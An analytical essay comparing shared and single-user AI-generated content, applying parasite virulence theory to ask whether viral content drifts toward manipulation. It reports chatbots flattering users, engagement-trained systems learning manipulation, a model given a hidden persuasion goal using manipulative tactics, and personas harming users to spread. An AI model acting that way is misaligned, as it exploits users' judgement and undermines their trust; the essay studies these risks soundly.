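# Whether AI-generated content that spreads between users becomes more manipulative than content used within one relationship

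## What is being compared, and what counts as manipulative?

AI-generated content can succeed by spreading between people, who repost, screenshot or imitate it, or by satisfying one person, who comes back for more. A hypothesis borrowed from the study of parasites holds that content that has to spread will tend to become more manipulative than content that only has to satisfy one person. Raymond Douglas, for instance, predicts in *Persona Parasitology* that chatbot personas (stable characters with their own name and style) will do more harm if they get users to post online than if they keep to a private relationship. The rival worry is that a chatbot that depends on one user's approval will learn to flatter that user.

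Some AI-generated content is used within one relationship, while other content spreads between users. As an example of the first, someone might ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether to take a new job, find the answer useful, and return a week later with another question. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of sampled conversations from March and April 2026 sought personal guidance. An example of the second is an April 2025 video by the influencer Alexia Ferrari, in which OpenAI's ChatGPT answers a question about how it would destroy young minds if it were the devil. The video received more than 382,000 likes, according to Weedston's Daily Dot article *‘I’d keep them distracted’*.

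The advice is single-user content, meaning AI-generated content whose success depends on one user staying satisfied or coming back. The video is shared content, whose success depends on users passing it on to others. These labels describe how content succeeds, so the same words can fall under either. If Ferrari had closed the app without filming, ChatGPT's answer would have remained single-user content.

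Selection occurs when some variants of content get kept, copied or rewarded more than others. It requires variation, unequal success, and copying that carries the successful variants forward. The devil question had all of these. According to Weedston, an author had published ChatGPT's answer to a similar question in October 2024, and a version about keeping "an entire nation sick" went viral on X about a week before Ferrari's video. People mostly copied the prompt, and each poster got a new answer from the model. When the Daily Dot put Ferrari's question to ChatGPT again, the reply covered many of the same themes in different words. So a format can spread and change even when the outputs differ, without anyone planning the result.

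### Where selection acts

Four kinds of selection affect AI output: users choose what to share, creators choose what to post, platforms rank posts, and developers train models on feedback.

Users discard most of what chatbots give them and post the remarkable parts. NDTV reported on one exchange in which ChatGPT mocked a user during a number game. The exchange drew 31 million views, and many commenters tried to get the same joke from the chatbot, some without success. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) recovered 507,714 ChatGPT interactions from images on Twitter. Because users chose which interactions to post, the sample is a poor guide to what ChatGPT usually wrote.

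Unlike ordinary users, creators post repeatedly and can track the engagement their posts get. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts with a program that estimates how heavily AI wrote or edited a text. Engagement (reactions and comments) per post rose 5.6% for authors whose AI use increased between the first and second half of their posting history, and fell 6.4% for those whose use decreased. The data are observational, so something else may have driven both changes, but an author who saw these results would see a reason to keep using AI.

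Platforms then decide how many people see each post. Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014) explained that headlines which withhold information tend to get many clicks, and that these clicks get the posts shown to more people and higher up the page. Yet in a survey, people preferred informative headlines 80% of the time. Ranking can also make posts with a particular trait less visible. Silverman and Huang's *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (2017) announced that Facebook would show people fewer posts that goad them into liking or sharing, using a model informed by hundreds of thousands of posts that its staff had reviewed.

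A developer's selection changes the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), for example, a language model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, and twenty simulated audience members each picked a favourite. The researchers kept the version that the majority preferred and trained the model to produce more text like it. But developers can reward things other than popularity. To reduce flattery in relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each of several invented scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written account of how Claude should behave.

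Posting, sharing and ranking affect which shared content spreads. A private reply that pleases its reader is not reproduced unless the developer collects the reader's reaction and trains on it. Users can also switch chatbots, but this selects between whole products, not individual replies. Single-user content should therefore change more slowly, roughly at the pace of model releases, while posts compete every day. However, a single training run can change the replies that every user of a chatbot receives.

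### What manipulation is

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposed definitions into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with some clear cases. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone hides nothing and creates no false belief, so accounts based on concealment or trickery exclude nagging. Accounts based on pressure exclude pure misdirection. Some philosophers conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover everything people call manipulation.

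A working definition of manipulation that covers most of these cases is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement rather than giving them reasons or accurate information. The influence does not have to be covert. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise treats covertness as common in manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

Manipulation doesn't require intent either, and for AI this matters more. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) explains how a system could learn to manipulate without anyone wanting it to. If developers reward a recommender for engagement, it may learn to steer people into a long video series, because people who have already put in time feel they ought to finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which an algorithm tries many variations of a platform's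 interface and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour. It could easily end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would not call them manipulative, because nobody intended the result. But selection involves no intent, so a definition that required it would exclude from the start most of what the parasite hypothesis is about.

The concept closest to manipulation is persuasion, which in the broad sense covers any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes much the same distinction, based on whether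 a person can consciously evaluate the reasons they are given.

Manipulation is also distinct from harm. Someone who plays on a friend's guilt to stop her returning to an abusive partner manipulates her but probably does her good, while honest advice can turn out badly. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage that manipulation always does to a person's ability to decide for herself, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and the resulting change is bad for her. The distinction matters because the biological argument concerns harm to the host, and evidence that shared content harms people more would not by itself show that it manipulates them more.

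### Four test cases

Accurate, graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs frighten smokers and may tell them nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nonetheless calls such portrayals "not obviously manipulative". One possible explanation is that the fear is proportionate to the danger. A warning that terrifies readers about a trivial risk exploits their judgement even if every sentence in it is true. Judging whether emotional language is manipulative therefore requires some view of how serious the danger is.

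An AI-generated picture of a cat flying an airliner is false, but it doesn't bypass anyone's judgement if the audience gets the joke. Falsehood becomes manipulative when someone uses it to produce a belief. Reposting can remove the caption or account name that made the joke obvious, so a more plausible picture might start as a joke and deceive people three reposts later, even if nobody alters the image.

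Praise is informative when it matches the merit of the work, but it exploits a user's wish to hear good news when it inflates their view of, say, a business plan to keep the conversation pleasant. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter in this way sycophancy. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) includes consistent flattery and agreement among ten categories of covert influence and links it to keeping users engaged. Flattery needs no audience beyond its target, and neither does the hypothetical fitness assistant in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which a developer has trained to maximise engagement and which plays on its user's worries about body image. Single-user content can clearly be manipulative, but how often it is remains an open question.

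A post that asks readers to "comment below" is an example of engagement bait, which Meta's *Engagement Bait* defines as explicitly requesting engagement such as likes, shares and comments, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people or raising money. Readers can see the request and ignore it. Its main target is arguably the ranking algorithm, since Silverman and Huang described the tactic as an attempt to take advantage of Facebook's News Feed to reach more people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar case from philosophy. A man feigns a suicide attempt so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The officer believes him. The psychiatrist does not, but hospital rules force her to admit him anyway. The man tricked the officer, but with the psychiatrist he only gamed the system. A bare "comment below" looks more like gaming the system.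 A post that shames people for scrolling past puts pressure on the reader, so the word manipulation fits it much better.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that viral AI content is "more manipulative" may mean that shared content is more manipulative on average than single-user content, that it becomes more manipulative over time, or that it does more total harm because more people see it.

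Let *N* be the number of times people encounter a body of content, *p* the proportion of those encounters that involve manipulation, and *h* the average harm of a manipulative encounter. Total harm is then *N* × *p* × *h*. The claim about averages compares *p* for shared and single-user content at one moment. (A fuller version would also compare how strong the manipulation is.) The claim about time concerns whether *p* rises, which is what drift toward manipulation means. The claim about total harm concerns the whole product, and it can be true when the other two are false. If *p* is 2% for both kinds of content and *h* is equal, a body of posts with 10 million views does a hundred times the harm of a body of private replies with 100,000 readings, only because people encounter it more often. But private conversations are so numerous that they could do more total harm than shared content,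 and Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one across society.

Shared content could also be more manipulative than private content on average without becoming more manipulative over time. This would happen if users had always preferred to share somewhat manipulative material. Alternatively, shared content might start out less manipulative than private flattery and get worse. Measurements taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish these possibilities. Only the claim about change over time is directly about selection building up over many rounds, and testing it requires repeated measurements of the same kind of content.

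### The problem of proxies

Very few studies measure manipulation itself. Carroll and colleagues found neither a consensus definition nor reliable tools for measuring it, and researchers have mostly counted something easier, such as outrage, falsehood or engagement bait. El and Zou checked their trained models for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Disinformation is a fairly good proxy for manipulation, but populist rhetoric is a weaker one because a speech can be populist and still give reasons. Wu and colleagues identified requests for engagement using a list of phrases such as "comment below" and "repost". Their engagement measure excludes reposts, so it captures how readers reacted to a post but not whether they passed it on.

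Even a careful count of manipulative tactics, if it treats them all alike, could rise while the effect on people stays the same. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning people over to a policy. In policy conversations, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one manipulative tactic when they also told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they did not. Participants were about equally likely to change their minds in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging an outside group was associated with more.

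A more serious problem for comparing shared and single-user content is that a proxy can be better at detecting manipulation in one than in the other. A private reply will almost never contain "comment below", so it scores zero on engagement bait however badly it exploits its reader, while a public post can hardly flatter one particular person's business plan. Researchers base their proxies for each kind of content on the faults typical of that kind, so a sycophancy rate for chatbot conversations cannot sensibly be compared with a rate of share requests on LinkedIn.

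Using the same detector on private replies and public posts can still produce a misleading comparison. Srivastav and colleagues found that simple classifiers often flagged harmless text because it shared vocabulary or style with manipulative text. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 items of each kind are manipulative, and that the detector catches 9 of them. If it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless private replies, it will flag about 59 replies per 1,000 in total. If public posts are more emotional in style and it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 108 per 1,000. Public posts would then appear nearly twice as manipulative, even though the true rates are the same.

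Measuring the effect on people avoids some of these problems, but a change of mind may come from good arguments as well as from manipulation. This limitation applies to Akbulut and colleagues' study, which compared participants who talked to a model with others who read static information cards. They also tested only conversations between one person and one model, so they did not measure the effect of content that spreads between users.

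## Why do biologists expect parasites that spread between hosts to do more harm?

The parasite hypothesis comes from research on virulence, the harm that a parasite does to its host. Biologists once expected this harm to fade over time, because a parasite that kills its host destroys what it lives on. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (Visher, Evensen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the conventional wisdom until the 1980s, when researchers began to ask whether harm might be linked to something that benefits the parasite. Biologists now call this idea the trade-off hypothesis. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015) credits it to Roy Anderson and Robert May, who used it in 1982 to explain patterns in myxomatosis, a viral disease of rabbits, and to Paul Ewald, who used it in 1983 to explain why some diseases carried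 by insects are so severe.

A parasite uses its host's resources to copy itself. The more copies it makes, the more likely its host is to infect others on contact. But copying also damages the host, and a host that dies early has less time to infect others. The most successful strain should therefore copy itself at a moderate rate and do a moderate amount of harm as a side effect.

Sometimes the harm a parasite does to its host also helps it spread, as when an infection causes coughing. The bacterium *Mycoplasma gallisepticum* makes house finches' eyes swell. *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* reports that the strains causing more swelling reached uninfected birds faster.

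### The trade-off as a formula

Let *R*₀ be the number of new infections that one infected host causes over the whole course of its infection, in a population where everyone else is uninfected. In simple models, selection favours the strain with the highest *R*₀, where

*R*₀ = β(*v*) / (μ + γ + *v*)

Here *v* is virulence, measured as the extra death rate the infection causes. Hosts die of other causes at rate μ and recover at rate γ. An infection ends when the host dies or recovers, so its average length is 1/(μ + γ + *v*). The transmission rate, β(*v*), is the number of new infections a host causes per day, and it depends on virulence. If it didn't, the best value of *v* for the parasite would be zero, and the older view that parasites should become harmless would be right.

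Suppose instead that transmission rises with virulence but with diminishing returns, so that β = *b*√*v*, where *b* is a constant. Setting the derivative of *R*₀ to zero gives μ + γ + *v* = 2*v*, so the virulence that maximizes *R*₀ is *v*\* = μ + γ. If μ + γ = 0.2 per day, a harmless infection would last five days on average. The most successful strain has a virulence of 0.2 per day, which cuts the average to two and a half days.

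If transmission instead rises in direct proportion to virulence, so that β = *bv*, then *R*₀ = *bv*/(μ + γ + *v*), which keeps rising towards *b* as *v* increases. No level of virulence is best, so selection increases harm without limit. The table compares the two cases, with *b* = 10 and μ + γ = 0.2.

| Virulence *v* (per day) | Average infection (days) | *R*₀ if β = 10√*v* | *R*₀ if β = 10*v* |
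|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 9.0 |

With diminishing returns, raising virulence from 0.05 to 0.2 doubles the transmission rate and shortens the infection by less than half, so the parasite spreads more overall. Raising it further to 0.8 doubles the rate again but shortens the infection by more than half, so the parasite spreads less.

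The result *v*\* = μ + γ also means that parasites should do more harm when infections end quickly for other reasons, because a parasite that kills its host then loses less time in which it could have spread. Experiments have given mixed results. Cressler and colleagues cite several in which parasites became more virulent when their hosts died early, and one in which replacing 80% of the host population made the parasite milder.

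Whether harm settles at a moderate level depends on whether the transmission curve flattens, which biologists have struggled to establish. For *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than 6,000 papers and found 29 studies they could combine. The combined data strongly supported the claims that faster-copying parasites do more harm and transmit more. But results varied so much within studies that the researchers could not tell whether the curves generally flatten. Visher and colleagues do list individual cases in which *R*₀ seems to peak at intermediate virulence, including HIV and human malaria.

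*R*₀ is also the wrong measure of a strain's success early in an epidemic, when how quickly each host infects others matters more than how many it infects in total. Visher and colleagues compare two imaginary strains whose hosts each meet two uninfected people a day. The first infects 50% of these contacts for two days, causing two new infections. The second infects 40% of them for five days and causes four, but it takes two and a half days to cause the first two. While uninfected hosts are plentiful, the first strain spreads faster, even though its *R*₀ is half as large. More harmful strains can therefore do well at the start of an epidemic and less well later.

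### Horizontal and vertical transmission

So far the argument has been about horizontal transmission, in which a parasite passes between hosts whether or not they are related. In vertical transmission it passes from parent to offspring, for instance through eggs or seeds. A parasite that spreads only this way needs its host to reproduce. If an infected plant makes 1,000 seeds and 5% of them carry a virus, the virus gets 50 new hosts. A harsher strain that halves the number of seeds gets only 25, unless it also infects a larger share of them.

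Vertical transmission therefore ties the parasite's success to the host's reproduction, so a parasite that harmed its host only after the last offspring had been born would lose nothing. Ewald proposed that parasites lie along a continuum, from those that spread mostly vertically and evolve to be mild or even helpful, to those that spread mostly horizontally and evolve to be more harmful. García-Ordóñez and Pagán (2024) call this the continuum hypothesis in *Vertical and horizontal transmission of plant viruses*.

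Purely vertical transmission is rare. *The evolution of transmission mode* (Antonovics, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of 127 kinds of bacteria that live with a host, of which 108 spread horizontally, 14 vertically and five by both routes. Eleven of the 14 vertical ones were mutualists, meaning they and their hosts benefited each other. This fits the continuum hypothesis, but a survey, unlike an experiment that changes the route of transmission, cannot show whether vertical transmission made the bacteria helpful or whether helpful bacteria were more likely to start spreading vertically.

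### An experiment with a plant virus

In *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, Pagán, Montes and colleagues (2014) ran such an experiment with cucumber mosaic virus, which spreads through both seeds and aphids. They infected *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant common in laboratories, with three strains of the virus and kept five separate lineages of each strain under each mode of transmission.

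For vertical transmission, the researchers grew 100 seeds from each infected plant, picked one infected seedling at random, and let it produce the next generation. For horizontal transmission, they rubbed sap from an infected plant onto ten fresh plants and picked one of those at random as the next source. Both procedures ran for five rounds. A third set of lineages alternated between the two routes.

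The researchers then put the evolved viruses and the original strains into plants from the original seed stock. They measured virulence as the proportion of seed weight lost to infection, so a value of 0.75 means infected plants produced 75% less seed by weight than uninfected ones.

| Virus strain | Original | After vertical rounds | After horizontal rounds | After alternating rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
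| Fny | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| LS | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| De72 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Vertical transmission made the Fny and LS strains clearly milder. They also became better at infecting seeds, with the share of infected seedlings rising from 3.1% to 12.3% for Fny and from 1.8% to 11.5% for LS. The changes in the De72 strain were small enough to be due to chance.

The plants changed as well. The vertically evolved viruses did even less harm in plants descended from the vertical lineages, with virulence between 0.43 and 0.55. But the original strains tended to do slightly more harm in these plants than in the original stock. The plants and viruses had adapted to each other, which left the plants more vulnerable to unfamiliar strains.

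Horizontal transmission did not make any strain more virulent, so the experiment supports only one half of the continuum hypothesis, that vertical transmission reduces harm. One possible reason is that the viruses were already suited to horizontal spread, as Pagán and colleagues think most wild viruses are. The method may also have contributed, because the researchers moved the sap by hand and chose the next source at random, so a virus gained little from being easier to transmit.

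In an earlier experiment by Stewart and colleagues with barley stripe mosaic virus, three to four rounds of horizontal transmission raised virulence and vertical transmission lowered it, according to García-Ordóñez and Pagán. The horizontally adapted viruses also became worse at spreading through seeds.

### How well the predictions hold

The contrast between vertical and horizontal transmission is among the better-supported parts of the theory. Cressler and colleagues conclude that both comparisons between species and experiments strongly support it. For plant viruses, García-Ordóñez and Pagán find that 74% of the relevant results support it, but they warn that this figure comes from only about 25 studies, many of which had other aims. There are clear exceptions. More virulent strains of raspberry ringspot virus infect seeds more often than mild ones do. Antonovics and colleagues describe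 an experiment in which plasmids (small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria) evolved for 500 generations at different host densities without shifting toward either route of transmission.

Virulence research, like research on manipulation, has a problem with proxies. The models describe death rates and transmission rates, but Cressler and colleagues found that very few experiments measure these. Most measure something easier, such as weight loss or anaemia, and some common measures of mortality can move in the opposite direction to the death rate in the models.

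Most parasites that spread vertically can also spread horizontally. Models predict that adding a vertical route reduces virulence even if that route is the less common one. As more hosts become infected, fewer uninfected hosts remain for the parasite to reach horizontally, so the vertical route becomes more important. This agrees with the plant experiment, where alternating between routes made two strains about as mild as vertical transmission alone. Phage lambda, a virus that can either burst a bacterium and spread or insert itself into the bacterium's DNA and be inherited, provides further support. When researchers released two strains together, the mostly horizontal one dominated early in the epidemic and the mostly vertical one took over as infections became common, as a mathematical model had predicted.

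A similar effect occurs when hosts meet only their neighbours. A fast-spreading strain soon surrounds itself with infected hosts, while a milder strain still has uninfected ones nearby. Cressler and colleagues find considerable experimental support for the prediction that restricted movement favours milder parasites. They conclude more generally that anything that makes uninfected hosts scarcer should reduce selection for transmission, and therefore reduce virulence.

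Competition inside a single host can increase harm without any change in how the parasite spreads. If two unrelated strains share a host, the one that uses fewer resources leaves more for the other. In rodent malaria, the most virulent strain dominated mixed infections. Close relatives should do less harm, because the resources one leaves go to another that shares its genes. The prediction reverses when parasites harm the host by cooperating. For example, some bacteria release molecules that collect iron from the host, and any bacterium nearby can use them. Mixed infections then include bacteria that use the iron without making the molecules, and the host suffers less.

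The evidence is weakest for parasites that survive outside the host. A parasite that can survive in soil or water loses less when its host dies, so it should evolve to be more harmful. Biologists call this the Curse of the Pharaoh. Across 16 human respiratory parasites, those that survived longer outside the body tended to kill more of the people they infected. But *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment and found no common relationship between virulence and transmission.

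One reason may be that growing fast inside a host makes a parasite less durable outside it. Silva and Koella (2025), in *Virulence Evolution*, stored spores of a mosquito parasite for up to 90 days and then exposed new mosquitoes to them. Spores from the more virulent lines lost more of their ability to infect.

Visher and colleagues conclude that the theory yields no universal predictions. A parasite that is new to its host may not face the trade-off at first, because it can still improve its transmission without any drawback. Its virulence might then rise, fall or stay the same as it spreads better.

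### What the prediction requires

The first two conditions below come from *Assessing the risk of vaccine-driven virulence evolution in SARS-CoV-2*, and the others follow from the models and experiments above. None is specific to living things, so they can also serve as a checklist for AI-generated content.

1. Variants differ in how well they spread, and their copies inherit the difference.
2. The traits that help a variant spread also harm the host. If a variant can spread better without doing more harm, selection for spread gives no reason to expect more harm.
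3. The extra spread outweighs what the variant loses when a damaged host stops passing it on.
4. New hosts remain plentiful. As they run out, keeping existing hosts becomes more valuable.
5. Variants that do not spread between hosts succeed only when their host does well. It is not enough for the host to remain infected, and competition between variants inside one host can favour harm anyway.

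## Does the biological prediction carry over to AI-generated content?

Douglas wrote *Persona Parasitology* in response to Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which described a group of mystical-sounding chatbot characters called Spiral Personas. Lopez thought most of them resembled parasites because they depended on their users and harmed them. Douglas asks what this comparison would predict if it were right. Three parasitologists read the post and found its parasitology broadly sensible.

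The argument starts from premises that are not very controversial. A parasite needs a host with resources, a way to take them, and a way to reach new hosts. People have time and attention, and language models can write text that persuades them to spend both. That text can then reach other people directly, or reach new models through their training data.

Lopez and Douglas differ on what reproduces. Lopez treats the persona as the agent. Douglas thinks the parasite is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. If Douglas is right, a persona can be warm and supportive, even sincerely so, while the pattern behind it spreads in ways that harm its users. The persona's friendliness would then be poor evidence that it is harmless.

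The remaining premises come from virulence research. One is that parasites face a trade-off between spreading from a host and keeping it alive, and that this trade-off differs between transmission routes. Douglas also assumes that parasites tend to specialise in one route because using all of them well is hard. Together, these premises imply that content that relies on different routes should come to do different amounts of harm.

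| Route | How the content succeeds | Biological comparison | Harm Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing relationship | One user keeps coming back for weeks or months | Close contact | Low, perhaps even a benefit |
| Posting on platforms | The user posts about it on Reddit or sets up Discord servers | A carrier, such as an insect | Higher, because the user only has to function long enough to post |
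| Training data | Text that the user uploads helps train later models | Survival outside the host | Potentially the highest, because the user is no longer needed |
| AI to AI | Models pass it to one another | Close contact between AIs | Unclear, but harming people carries no penalty |

The low harm in the first row is compatible with manipulation. Douglas worries about personas that make users as devoted as possible while leaving them just able to function, and he puts AI romantic partners in the same category. On platforms, a visibly unwell user may win over fewer people, but a dramatic breakdown could also attract attention, in which case the harm would directly help the persona spread, as coughing helps a respiratory virus.

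For the last two routes, the argument only removes a selection pressure against harm. If a persona's text can reach a future model after its user has stopped talking to it, harming that user no longer slows the persona's spread. But selection would favour harm only if harm also helped the text get into the training data. Douglas is unsure what would happen between AIs, and the main reason for worry is that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals.

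All these predictions concern harm. They extend to manipulation only if manipulating users is an effective way to get them to post. This may be true of a persona that urges its user to tell others about it, but people share many chatbot replies simply because they are funny.

### Content that stays with one user

The first row of the table fits the biology badly. Close contact spreads a parasite to a new host, but a persona that one person talks to for months has not reached anyone else. Those months correspond to a long infection, which helps a parasite only if it leads to new infections. The relationship is not a case of vertical transmission either, because the persona does not pass to the user's children.

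Selection on single-user content therefore has to work through retention and training, as users leave chatbots they dislike and developers train on the reactions of those who stay. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* doubted that this counts as evolution, because developers produce models by training them, and copying a finished model introduces no errors for selection to act on. Another replied that popular models bring their companies more resources, and that the companies then train their next models with similar methods and data. Traits do carry over from one model to the next, but developers influence which ones do, so they can keep a chatbot's patience and try to train out its flattery.

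This process resembles vertical transmission more closely than anything in Douglas's table does, because a model has successors only if its users keep the company in business. The resemblance is imperfect because a seed-borne virus needs a plant healthy enough to make seeds, while a developer needs users to come back or click a thumbs-up. The need to retain users discourages harm only to the extent that people leave products that harm them, and some may come back because they are lonely or dependent.

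### A small model

A simple model, with numbers invented only for illustration, makes these assumptions explicit. Let *m* be the strength of manipulation in a piece of content, from 0 to 1. Each current user brings in *s* new users per week, and a proportion *d* of current users drop out each week. The average user therefore stays for 1/*d* weeks and brings in *s*/*d* others in total, which has the same form as the trade-off formula for parasites. Selection for spread favours the value of *m* with the highest *s*/*d*, while selection for retention favours the value with the highest 1/*d*.

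Suppose first that manipulation makes people share more but also drives them away, with each increase in manipulation driving away more people than the last, so that *s* = 1 + 4*m* and *d* = 0.1 + 0.4*m*². With no manipulation, users stay ten weeks on average and bring in ten others. At *m* = 0.31 they stay about seven weeks but bring in 2.2 people a week, for a total of 16.2, the highest for any value of *m*. Users stay longest at *m* = 0, so the parasite hypothesis holds in this case.

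The other rows of the table change the assumptions. Mild manipulation might make users dependent, so they stay longer. Or sharing manipulative content might damage the sharer's reputation, so people share it less.

| Assumptions | *s* | *d* | Spread peaks at | Time kept peaks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation increases sharing and drives users away | 1 + 4*m* | 0.1 + 0.4*m*² | *m* = 0.31 | *m* = 0 |
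| It increases sharing, and mild manipulation creates dependence | 1 + 4*m* | 0.1 − 0.1*m* + 0.4*m*² | *m* = 0.36 | *m* = 0.125 |
| It costs sharers reputation and drives users away | 1 − *m* | 0.1 + 0.4*m*² | *m* = 0 | *m* = 0 |
| It costs sharers reputation, and mild manipulation creates dependence | 1 − *m* | 0.1 − 0.1*m* + 0.4*m*² | *m* = 0 | *m* = 0.125 |

In the last row, content that spreads between users becomes less manipulative than content used within one relationship, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. This is because people avoid sharing manipulative content, while a chatbot that manipulates its user a little keeps that user longer.

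The outcome depends on the direction of two effects. The first is whether a little manipulation makes users leave or stay, which determines whether single-user content becomes manipulative. The second is whether people share more or less when manipulation rises above the level that keeps them longest. In all four rows, the dropout curve is flat at that level, so slightly more manipulation drives away almost no users. If it increases sharing, shared content ends up more manipulative than single-user content. If it reduces sharing, shared content ends up less manipulative, unless both kinds of content already have zero manipulation.

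If dropout rises steeply from the start, the result depends on the size of the effects as well as their signs. With *s* = 1 + 4*m* and *d* = 0.1 + 0.5*m*, a little manipulation raises dropout by a larger percentage than it raises sharing. Both peaks are then at zero manipulation, even though people share manipulative content more.

Whether content becomes more or less manipulative also depends on where it starts relative to the peak. Under the first row's assumptions, posts that started at *m* = 0.5 would become less manipulative until they reached the peak at 0.31. And while a format is new, as in the early stage of an epidemic, the weekly growth rate, *s* − *d*, matters more than the total, *s*/*d*. In the first row, the growth rate rises from 0.9 at *m* = 0 to 4.5 at *m* = 1, so selection could favour much more manipulative versions at first than it does later. Viral posts may never get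 past this early stage.

### Harmful ideas before AI

Researchers compared ideas to infections decades before today's chatbots. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976), in *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, modelled a trait that everyone is born without and some people acquire before adulthood, such as a skill or an infectious disease. Later models by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, and by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, showed that culture can lead people to behave in ways that genetic evolution alone would not predict. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, considered neither demonstration conclusive. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, for example, had not let genes and culture evolve together, so their work showed little about how far genetic evolution would constrain culture.

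Boyd and Richerson also explained why people would be open to harmful ideas. Learning from others saves people a lot of trial and error, but only if they mostly accept what those around them believe, and this credulity also leaves them open to harmful beliefs.

However, an idea can harm people without being a parasite. Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, argue that anyone who calls a cultural item a parasite has to explain how it could come to have a purpose that conflicts with those of the people who hold it. They reject the looser test of whether the item is biologically maladaptive, because contraception, for example, reduces the number of children people have but serves the wishes of those who use it. They reserve the term for certain systems of false belief that cultural evolution has shaped and that work against their believers' interests.

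Their main example is the European witch-hunts, which they examine further in *‘Viral’ Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019). Around 1590, people in and around the German city of Trier believed that witches flew to large night-time gatherings called sabbats. Suspects under torture could therefore name others they had seen there, including people from distant places. Interrogators had usually accepted up to 20 names, but one suspect in the region gave 60. The hunts killed hundreds of people, and Trier never again let one get so out of control. But news sheets, sermons and a book by a local bishop spread the ideas, and similar hunts followed in cities such as Bamberg and Würzburg. In Holland, however, people who mentioned the sabbat tended to picture a modest dance nearby, and hunts seldom went beyond a few executions.

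Hofhuis and Boudry conclude that beliefs which happened to cause larger witch hunts spread further because of the attention those hunts received. The parasite hypothesis depends on this kind of link between harm and spread. The finding also counts against McGinn, who argues in *The Parasitic Meme* that a harmful idea must stay relatively benign because it needs its host. The ideas in Trier could ruin the city and still spread, because they had already reached other places. But this is one historical episode, which Hofhuis and Boudry chose because it looked like a good fit for the hypothesis, and they do not measure how often each version of the belief led to new hunts. They also think that most culture benefits the people who carry it, and that the worst hunts eventually provoked so much resistance that later ones became milder.

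### Do ideas get copied at all?

Selection can build on a successful variant only if copies resemble it. Gabora and Aerts (2005), in *Distilling the Essence of an Evolutionary Process*, object that people rework each idea in light of what they already believe, rather than storing it and passing it on whole. Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, similarly objects that although anyone can copy an online post perfectly and effortlessly, users mostly change what they pass on or put it in a new context. Douglas also concedes that information patterns can mix freely, so a "strain" of persona is less stable than a strain of virus.

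Acerbi relies partly on a study of Facebook from before it had a share button. Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, traced 4,087 memes, meaning texts that users copied and pasted into their own status updates, sometimes with changes. Acerbi reports that 11 in 100 copies differed from the original on average, and calls this rate extremely high. But Adamic and colleagues give the figure for a single meme, which began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", and call it modest. People posted one version more than 470,000 times without changing a word. When someone did change a phrase, such as "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", later copies often kept the change. So these texts inherited variations, at least when people copied them by hand.

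The study gives less support to the idea that selection on those variations was strong. For most memes, Adamic and colleagues could explain the popularity of the different versions using a model in which every copy is equally likely to be copied again, whatever it says. Most changes of wording apparently didn't affect how often a version was copied. Memes also didn't settle on a single best version over time.

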